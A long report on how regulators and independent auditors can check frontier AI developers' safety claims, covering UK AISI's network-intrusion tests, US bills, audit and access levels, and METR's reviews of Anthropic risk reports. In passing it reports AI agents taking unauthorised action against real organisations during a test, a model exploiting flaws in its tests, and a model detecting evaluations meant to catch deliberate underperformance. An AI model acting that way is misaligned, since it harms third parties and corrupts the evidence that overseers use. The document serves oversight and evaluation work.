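The problem at the FAA is a version of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery or friendship. Von Knebel describes a form called information capture, which happens in two main ways. A company can overwhelm a regulator with complicated material, or it can hand over only the evidence that suits it. A regulator without the means to check will then base its decisions on whatever the company supplied.

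A long AI safety report gives an inexperienced official far more than they can assess, while leaving out most of the test transcripts behind the results. A company could cause this problem without meaning to, because its own staff decide which results to include. An official who has run similar tests is more likely to notice that something is missing.

However, technical staff can also be captured by the industry. Regulators who want AI expertise often have to hire from the industry, and some of those hires will want to go back. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their last year in office. But von Knebel also cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, presumably because toughness signals competence. If that holds for AI, officials who want industry jobs have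 a reason to learn the subject properly and ask hard questions.

Capture also works through social pressure. Regulators may come to see people in the industry as colleagues, or defer to their higher status. An engineer who used to work at an AI company may be more exposed to this than a lawyer who has never met anyone there, even though the engineer is better at reading the evidence.

Information capture is a reason for governments to get a second opinion, but that opinion could come from academics or independent auditors instead of in-house staff. Outside advice has its own problems. Only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, and critics said industry had too much weight in the group. Von Knebel concludes that governments should bring in outside knowledge but also build enough capacity to evaluate claims themselves. That capacity matters more if the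 outside experts disagree, or if most of them have worked for the companies in question.

### A government test of a company's claim

The best protection against information capture is evidence from outside the company. UK AISI provided some in December 2026, when it published a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for cyber danger, "Critical", when it launched the model in November. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets this threshold by either finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

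UK AISI tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. Unlike UK AISI's earlier practice networks, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for a model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies.

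GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its finished runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier networks.

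Twelve successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. That's easily high enough to show that the model has the ability, at least under the test conditions, but those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. There was also no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

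UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold. The results are mainly relevant to the part of the definition about attacking a well-defended target from start to finish. Tests on a single simulated network can't show that a model would find unknown flaws in many real systems.

The test is a good example of the fourth check, whether a result recurs when someone else runs the experiment. UK AISI used its own network, so OpenAI couldn't have tuned the model to it or chosen an easy one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that Zero Energy wasn't easy for every recent model, and it fits OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol only "High".

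The comparison with April shows why a government would want a permanent team for this. That month, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish an easier test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI then built harder networks, and the hardest was completed the first time it was used to test OpenAI's new models. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive. An agency that had bought a single set of tests in April would have had little use for it by December.

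Still, this was an easier case than many that a regulator would face. OpenAI had already said its model was dangerous, and UK AISI agreed. Checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder, because a failed attack may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. UK AISI also has no legal power to demand a model. OpenAI gave it a pre-release version with the safeguards off, which it tested from 10 to 13 November, but another company could decline. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but much less of a record in testing.

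Employing skilled people doesn't guarantee safe tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which AI agents with access to the open internet took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A government that runs dangerous experiments needs to supervise them at least as carefully as it expects companies to supervise theirs.

### Three bills in Congress

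The United States is now deciding how much of this work its own officials should do. Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most on who would run the tests.

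| Bill | Who would test the models | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Oversees the system and can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Decides whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Tests models before release or internal use, sets safety standards and can block a release |

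The FRONTIER Act would require the least from government engineers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the version introduced in July, which Trahan has since revised. That version would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would make the rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee the private verifiers. Officials would need to know whether a verifier had properly attacked a simulated network, but they wouldn't need to carry out the attack themselves. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post criticizing the July version, argued that the bill did too little to set up the office responsible for all this.

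Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had earlier praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Private verifiers would test the model, but a government official would decide whether to approve it. That official would need to notice if a verifier's report was badly argued, probably while the company was pressing for an answer.

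The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what supporters of in-house expertise want. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its outline on 19 November. In the statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

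Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. This would cover risks that a system card published at release can miss. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. To enforce such a limit, the centre's staff would have to measure those abilities during development rather than wait for a finished report.

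Government testing has some practical advantages while the industry is small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan that relied on private assessors. It points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. But it warns that a mandatory government check is limited by the agency's capacity to carry it out. An agency that couldn't keep up with new models would have to delay them or approve them without proper testing.

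Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The Secretary could therefore have to decide whether to halt a model before there are embedded evaluators to supply the evidence.

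## The case for independent auditors with access to company evidence

A private auditor could read the same transcripts as a government engineer if the company or the law gave them access. People who favour auditing think published evidence isn't enough to check safety reports, because much of the important evidence should stay secret. They also doubt that governments will have enough experts to check the reports alone.

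*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues at length for independent auditing of AI companies. It defines auditing as outside experts using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditors could be businesses or nonprofits.

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this information private. A full description of the filters that stop a model from helping with weapons would help people get around them, and training methods are trade secrets. Even if a company published everything, most of the people who rely on its models, such as hospitals, insurers and legislators, couldn't interpret it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that these people need an expert they trust to examine the evidence and explain what it shows. Other industries already work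 this way. Companies open their private accounts to financial auditors and pay penetration testers to try to break into their computer systems.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, but they are frank about what an audit can't show.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who tests only one model can assess it correctly and still give a false impression of the danger. The company may have a more capable research model that its own staff use with fewer restrictions, or it may loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently when connected to other software. Even if the company protects its public product well, its model weights may be easy to steal, and a thief could run the model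 without the safeguards the auditor tested. A company-wide audit would also cover computing hardware and how managers make decisions about safety.

### Four levels of assurance

Some audits can establish much more than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, an auditor spends between a few weeks and a few months on one AI system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning, turn off its safety filters, and see a limited set of internal documents. But the auditor has to take the company's word for how it trained the model, whether staff follow the written procedures, and whether it has other models it hasn't mentioned. The conclusion is modest, for example that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new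 kinds of cyberattack.

An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers are using. This can expose sloppy work or selective reporting of the most favourable results. The auditor might conclude that the company's tests gave the results it reported and that it followed its own procedure for approving the release. Those conclusions assume that the samples are typical and that the company isn't deliberately deceiving anyone.

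At AAL-3, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for years. The company gives the auditors access to everything, including the full internals of its models, its training data and its staff's messages about safety, and they can investigate whatever worries them. They monitor the company continuously and track its computing power closely enough to rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. This assurance depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

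AAL-4, very high assurance, is for auditors who expect a well-funded company to cheat if it can. Several teams work separately, inspect buildings without warning, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Cryptographic records make it hard for anyone to alter a log unnoticed. The auditors could then tell whether the company had kept to an agreed restriction, even if it had tried to evade it. They would still have to trust a few things, such as well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues think verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China might require audits like this.

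One very loose estimate is that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that is a small amount for a company that spends billions on AI.

When the paper came out in January 2026, the best existing work was at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report, one that predates the report on Claude Opus 4.6, among the first audits at that level. Most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has. The researchers recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if someone paid to develop standard methods and ways of protecting companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4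 in late 2027 with heavy investment, but they were unsure of both dates.

The top two levels are difficult because the auditor has to show that nothing is missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature in a moment. To rule out a hidden model, auditors would need reliable ways to prove what a company's chips have been doing, and those methods are still at the research stage. The evidence auditors want is also mixed with trade secrets. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but it takes too much computing power to use on this scale. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that keeps both the model and the tests secret during an evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

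Companies could try some simpler measures now. Auditors could work permanently inside the company, as inspectors do at American nuclear power plants, and employees could get rewards for reporting anything the company had hidden. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to pilot measures like these, but doubt that methods that depend so heavily on vetting people would work on a large scale.

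For now, an auditor probably wouldn't catch a company that was determined to lie. An AAL-2 audit is much better suited to finding honest mistakes, such as a broken test that nobody at the company has noticed.

### How much access evaluators get

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the company lets them see. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that involves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to specify it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

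Evaluators' access has three parts: what they can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they get. With "black-box" access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train it further on their own data. With "white-box" access, they can examine and change everything inside it.

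Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels and match each to a standard the Code recognises. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Working days | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training and internal tests, and more detail on safeguards | At least 20 | "Best practice" |
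| AL2 | Grey-box | How the company ran its tests | At least 20 | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Full test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a model that poses little risk, AL2 for a big jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

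Even AL1 requires more than some evaluators have had. Apollo Research and UK AISI got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues found no case of a company giving outsiders more than 20 working days, and no case of an outside evaluator getting white-box access to a model whose weights the company keeps private.

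Companies have some reason to be careful about giving access, because an evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and one who works for several companies might pass on ideas without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do. They judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

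Charnock and colleagues' matching of access levels to the Code is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that people could reasonably disagree with it. The EU AI Office might interpret "appropriate" access differently. The access levels also don't correspond exactly to the assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit gives. For example, Brundage and colleagues let an AAL-1 auditor see the scores a model gives to possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues classify as grey-box access.

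### One claim examined three ways

Suppose again that a system card contains the sentence "The model cannot break into a company's network without human help", and that the developer bases this claim on twenty failed attempts against a practice network.

An evaluator with only public access has to wait until the model is on sale and can then test only the version customers get. That version's filters will probably block most attacks, so repeated failures mainly show that the filters work. Unless an attack succeeds, the evaluator can say little about what the model could do for someone who got past the filters or stole the weights.

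With fuller access to the model, an evaluator can switch off its filters and test it much harder. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI let models use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million in its simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A developer that stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens might have found only that the model can't break into a network within that limit.

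By reading the model's reasoning, the evaluator can also find signs that it suspects a test, which the answers alone would not show. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

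Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word would help evaluators measure rare events. Suppose an attack works only if the model types a particular command at one point, and it does so once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who ran twenty attempts would have about a 2% chance of seeing the command. With access to the probabilities at that point, the evaluator could calculate the chance of that command directly.

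Internal records can reveal things that even a skilled outsider couldn't find by testing the product. The developer's transcripts might show that six of the twenty attempts ended because a tool crashed, leaving only fourteen real failures. That would raise the highest success rate compatible with the results from 14% to 19%. The records might also show that the developer tried two sets of tools and reported only the set with which the model failed, or that it tested an earlier version than the one it released. They could also reveal that the company's staff were already using a stronger model.

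Reading the transcripts can also lower estimates of a model's capability. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in the tests in some of its successful attempts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

To check the claim about company networks properly, an auditor would need both the records and the model. The transcripts can show that the developer ran a poor test, but the auditor would have to run the model to find out what it would do in a better one.

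### The jobs an outsider can do

A safety report that mentions "external testing" may not make clear what the outsiders were asked to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides this work by purpose. Outsiders can test the model with their own methods ("robustness"), check the developer's work ("confirmation"), or provide extra staff and expertise for the developer's own tests ("supplementation").

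Outsiders who use their own methods are the most likely to find something the developer never thought of. They may also try to break through the model's safeguards as an attacker would.

One way to confirm a developer's result is replication, in which outsiders rerun the test with the same prompts and scoring. This can reveal that the scoring was biased, or that the result changes when the prompt is worded slightly differently. But rerunning a bad test gives another bad result, so outsiders also need to review the method. They might ask whether questions about dangerous pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. Review works best while the developer can still change the test, but the Forum warns that reviewers won't catch errors that appear only when somebody runs it.

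Reviewers can also check the whole argument of a safety report, from the test results to the decision to release the model, for weak steps and unstated assumptions. METR did this kind of work when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone could train the published model further, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could give it a "High" level of ability in biology or hacking, as defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tried to do this itself by training the model to be as dangerous as possible, then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with the experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company didn't ask them to repeat the experiment because few organisations outside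 the major AI labs have the equipment and expertise for it.

On the experts' advice, OpenAI changed how it did the training. It published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This was a sensible use of outsiders' time, because they could improve the experiment before any release of the model's weights, which a company can't undo. But they couldn't confirm the results independently. If they thought a different kind of training would make the model more dangerous, they had to persuade OpenAI to try it.

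The Forum and Brundage's group disagree about who should set the scope of an audit. The Forum, which represents the developers, describes a system in which developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an investigation if they find something worrying. They also say auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If developers set the scope, they can ask outsiders to replicate a test the developers already know is sound and leave out a doubtful one.

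### Licensed private verifiers

Some legislators want governments to decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, and private organisations to do the audits. Bills usually call these organisations independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The Office of Rep. Trahan (June 2026) supports the idea, arguing that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same new technology as the AI companies.

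That document was about the Great American AI Act, a broad discussion draft. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require some developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. This requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

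That second job is much harder because the bill requires enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. A verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and two competent verifiers could easily agree on every test result but reach opposite conclusions.

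To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. The government would have to revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier would keep its licence in the second case if it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix that the developer ignored. These rules would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though they might also encourage them to report every conceivable one.

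California has passed a weaker law, SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out, by January 2028, how auditors can apply for official recognition as IVOs and how they can lose it. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court could consider an audit, but the audit wouldn't settle the case.

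Legislators had considered giving companies much more in return. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the original bill would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. If the verifier was careless, injured people could have been left with nobody to sue. Another version, which California Assembly staff analysed, would have set up a state commission to write standards for auditors. The final law includes neither the protection from lawsuits nor the commission.

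Other states are at earlier stages. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for it. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot.

Illinois is the only state so far to require audits of frontier developers, and it doesn't use licensed verifiers. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements on safety frameworks, and assesses its internal controls. The law entitles the auditor to all the material this requires, which outsiders otherwise have to negotiate to see.

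But an audit can only be as demanding as the standard it uses. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies but set few standards for their quality. Even the best framework SaferAI scored in 2025 got only about a third of the available marks. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a company was fully following a framework that scored this low.

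### Whether audits would keep governments ignorant

A government that receives a favourable audit every year may see little reason to learn how the tests work. It could end up like the aviation officials who approved the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding MCAS, but reliant on a private auditor instead of the manufacturer. Legislators might also decide that compulsory audits had solved the problem and refuse to pay for technical staff.

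Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry. They want private organisations to carry out most audits because they think governments will struggle to keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. But they say a purely private system would be inadequate. Governments would have to set minimum standards for auditors, supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading work. They think governments would probably have to take part directly in audits at AAL-4, since some of the evidence would involve national security.

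A government can't do much of this without learning the subject. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to find "every element" of a verifier's plan adequate before granting a licence, and notice when its methods had become obsolete. The bill provides for panels of outside experts to advise them, but the officials would still make the decision. The government would need fewer people than if it tested every model itself, but some would need to know just as much.

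A full audit report would also teach officials much more than a system card does, because the auditor would already have found the crashed runs and compared the company's procedures with what its staff actually do. If officials doubted a report, they could pay a second auditor to repeat part of the work with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest inspecting auditors this way, and a small office could use the method to identify careless ones.

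Independent audits only work if officials see the full report. In Illinois, the developer can redact the audit before sending it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, for the same broad reasons California allows. The developer must keep the complete version, but DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't explicitly give any state body a right to see it. An official who wants to know why the auditor was satisfied might therefore find that the company has removed the explanation. The first audits aren't due until 2028, so Illinois legislators still have time to add a right to see the full report.

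## Whether a report can be judged from its text

Auditors are expensive and need companies to give them access, so it matters how much a careful reader could find out without them. The best evidence on this comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which published reviews of three Anthropic risk documents between October 2025 and May 2026, each time after seeing non-public material. METR listed its objections one by one and tried to note where it had relied on non-public evidence, so anyone can check which faults were visible in the published text.

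### The survey behind one sentence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers the whole company and assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk. In a five-page section on automated research and development (R&D), Anthropic is concerned that a model able to do nearly all the work of human researchers could speed up a field such as cyberwarfare, or AI itself. That could upset the balance of power between countries or leave people unable to control AI. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it believed Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, was not at or very close to the point of fully automating research.

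Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support that belief by themselves. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic conclude that the model was less capable than an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. The model did so well on most tasks in another set that the results could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

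Participants in the survey judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model take actions and keep track of its work). The threshold was a chance of more than 50%. Anthropic gave the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

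The 16 people Anthropic asked gave more mixed answers at first than this statement suggests. A reader would naturally take it to mean that all 16 had said no. In the first answers, which Anthropic had published in the model's system card, eleven people thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then privately contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely" and explained that several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. Anthropic wrote that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

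More problems came out when Anthropic shared the survey questions and summaries of these follow-ups with METR. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well be right, but it had counted a missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that one person didn't directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups.

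The least worrying answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was 0.1% had to choose the same option, so even 16 such answers wouldn't show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. Anthropic named it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after AI Safety Level 4, which the survey was meant to help rule in or out. At the start of the form, Anthropic told staff that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also asked staff to assume only "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but left that word out of the Risk Report, which made the result seem to cover larger improvements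 than it did.

None of this suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company itself had published the split in the first answers, and it wrote in the system card that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". Because of that doubt, it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### Where each fault was visible

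METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the Risk Report as published and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. Together they contain nine objections to the section on automated research. METR calls an objection "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. The table shows the least access a reader would have needed to raise each objection.

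| Fault | Where a reader could find it | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doesn't argue for treating AI research as an early sign of automation in other fields | Risk Report | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it | Risk Report | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do in their work | Risk Report | Significant |
| Only 16 people answered | Risk Report | Minor |
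| Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers | System card | Minor |
| The lowest possible answer was "under 50%" | Survey form | Significant |
| The title and wording could have influenced the answers | Survey form | Minor |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" | Survey form | Minor |
| One person never directly answered | Private correspondence | Significant |

A reader could have found three of the five significant faults in the Risk Report itself. Two of them are gaps in the argument. Anthropic reasons that if Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level AI researcher, it can't automate AI research. It treats AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, so it concludes that the model can't automate those either, and that the risk of a catastrophe is therefore very low. METR thinks the proxy is probably a good one, but says Anthropic should have argued for it, for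 example by comparing the model with human experts in several fields. (METR didn't investigate this itself, since it lacks expertise in some of them.)

The other gap is that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, the work would not be fully automated but could still go much faster. Readers had reason to ask about this, because the median estimate among the staff Anthropic surveyed was that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%.

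METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and it doubts that people can estimate such effects accurately. It is even more sceptical when people who haven't used a model much have to guess what it could do with much better tools. Anthropic had deliberately surveyed a broader group than the heavy users it asked in earlier surveys, and it acknowledged in the system card that people without much experience of a model may struggle to judge it. A reader who knew the productivity research could have raised this doubt without seeing the survey form.

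At least one outside reader noticed how much depended on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card from around the time of the model's release, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's usual tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and that the company had gone ahead on the basis of an employee survey. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the protections it had chosen. Similarly, METR in May accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it.

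A careful reader could also see part of the 50% problem. Anthropic had published the threshold as "over 50% probability", so a "no" meant only "less likely than not". But the reader couldn't know whether the form let staff give a lower figure elsewhere, or whether Anthropic had such figures and hadn't published them.

The missing answer was much harder to find, and METR didn't catch it at first. In March it had reviewed another Anthropic document that cited the same survey as "0 of 16". METR checked the system card, found the first answers, and criticised Anthropic for overstating the result. But it also wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative after the follow-ups. This was a fair reading of what Anthropic had published, but it was wrong about one of the five. Although METR is a specialist evaluator and had an unredacted copy of the document it was reviewing, it still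 needed to see what had happened in the survey to catch the error.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR's criteria for assessing each major claim include adequacy of information and analytical rigour. For adequacy of information, it asks whether the company has presented its evidence clearly, and whether it could easily clear up any ambiguity by sharing more. For analytical rigour, it asks whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is realistic about the strength of its evidence. Each gets a rating of "sufficient", "significant issues" or "critical issues". METR keeps "critical" for faults serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion.

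METR then states separately whether it agrees with the claim, and for this it can use evidence from anywhere. Its ratings of the three claims at the centre of Anthropic's argument were:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
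| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

These ratings are from the updated review and assume that Anthropic will disclose the missing survey answer. In its original review, METR (2026) listed the omission as a significant issue with the information.

METR therefore agrees with Anthropic's premise and its conclusion, but isn't sure that the conclusion follows from the premise. It reached the conclusion mainly from evidence outside the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, including tests of how long a software task the model could complete. The model had also been publicly available for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

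Anthropic had privately given METR further reassurance, including details of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but says it still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low. It says it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the original Risk Report.

This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a safety report to inform the decision to release a model, because the company makes that decision before the model has had months of public use. METR says that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some of the faults as critical if the answers hadn't satisfied it. A fault that METR rated significant in May might therefore have been rated critical in February. The ratings depend on everything METR knows about the model as well as on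 the quality of the report.

Public use is also weaker evidence about research inside a single company than about research in general, because outsiders might not hear for some time that a model had greatly sped up its own developer's work. The review also came late because Anthropic had already announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR notes that neither the report nor its review applies to that model.

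### What access added to the sabotage reviews

METR's two earlier reviews were about sabotage by the model itself. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in March 2026 it reviewed the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. Both times it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of the report, a draft review by its internal critics, samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. For example, it asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and whether the model had abilities that METR couldn't see with the access it had.

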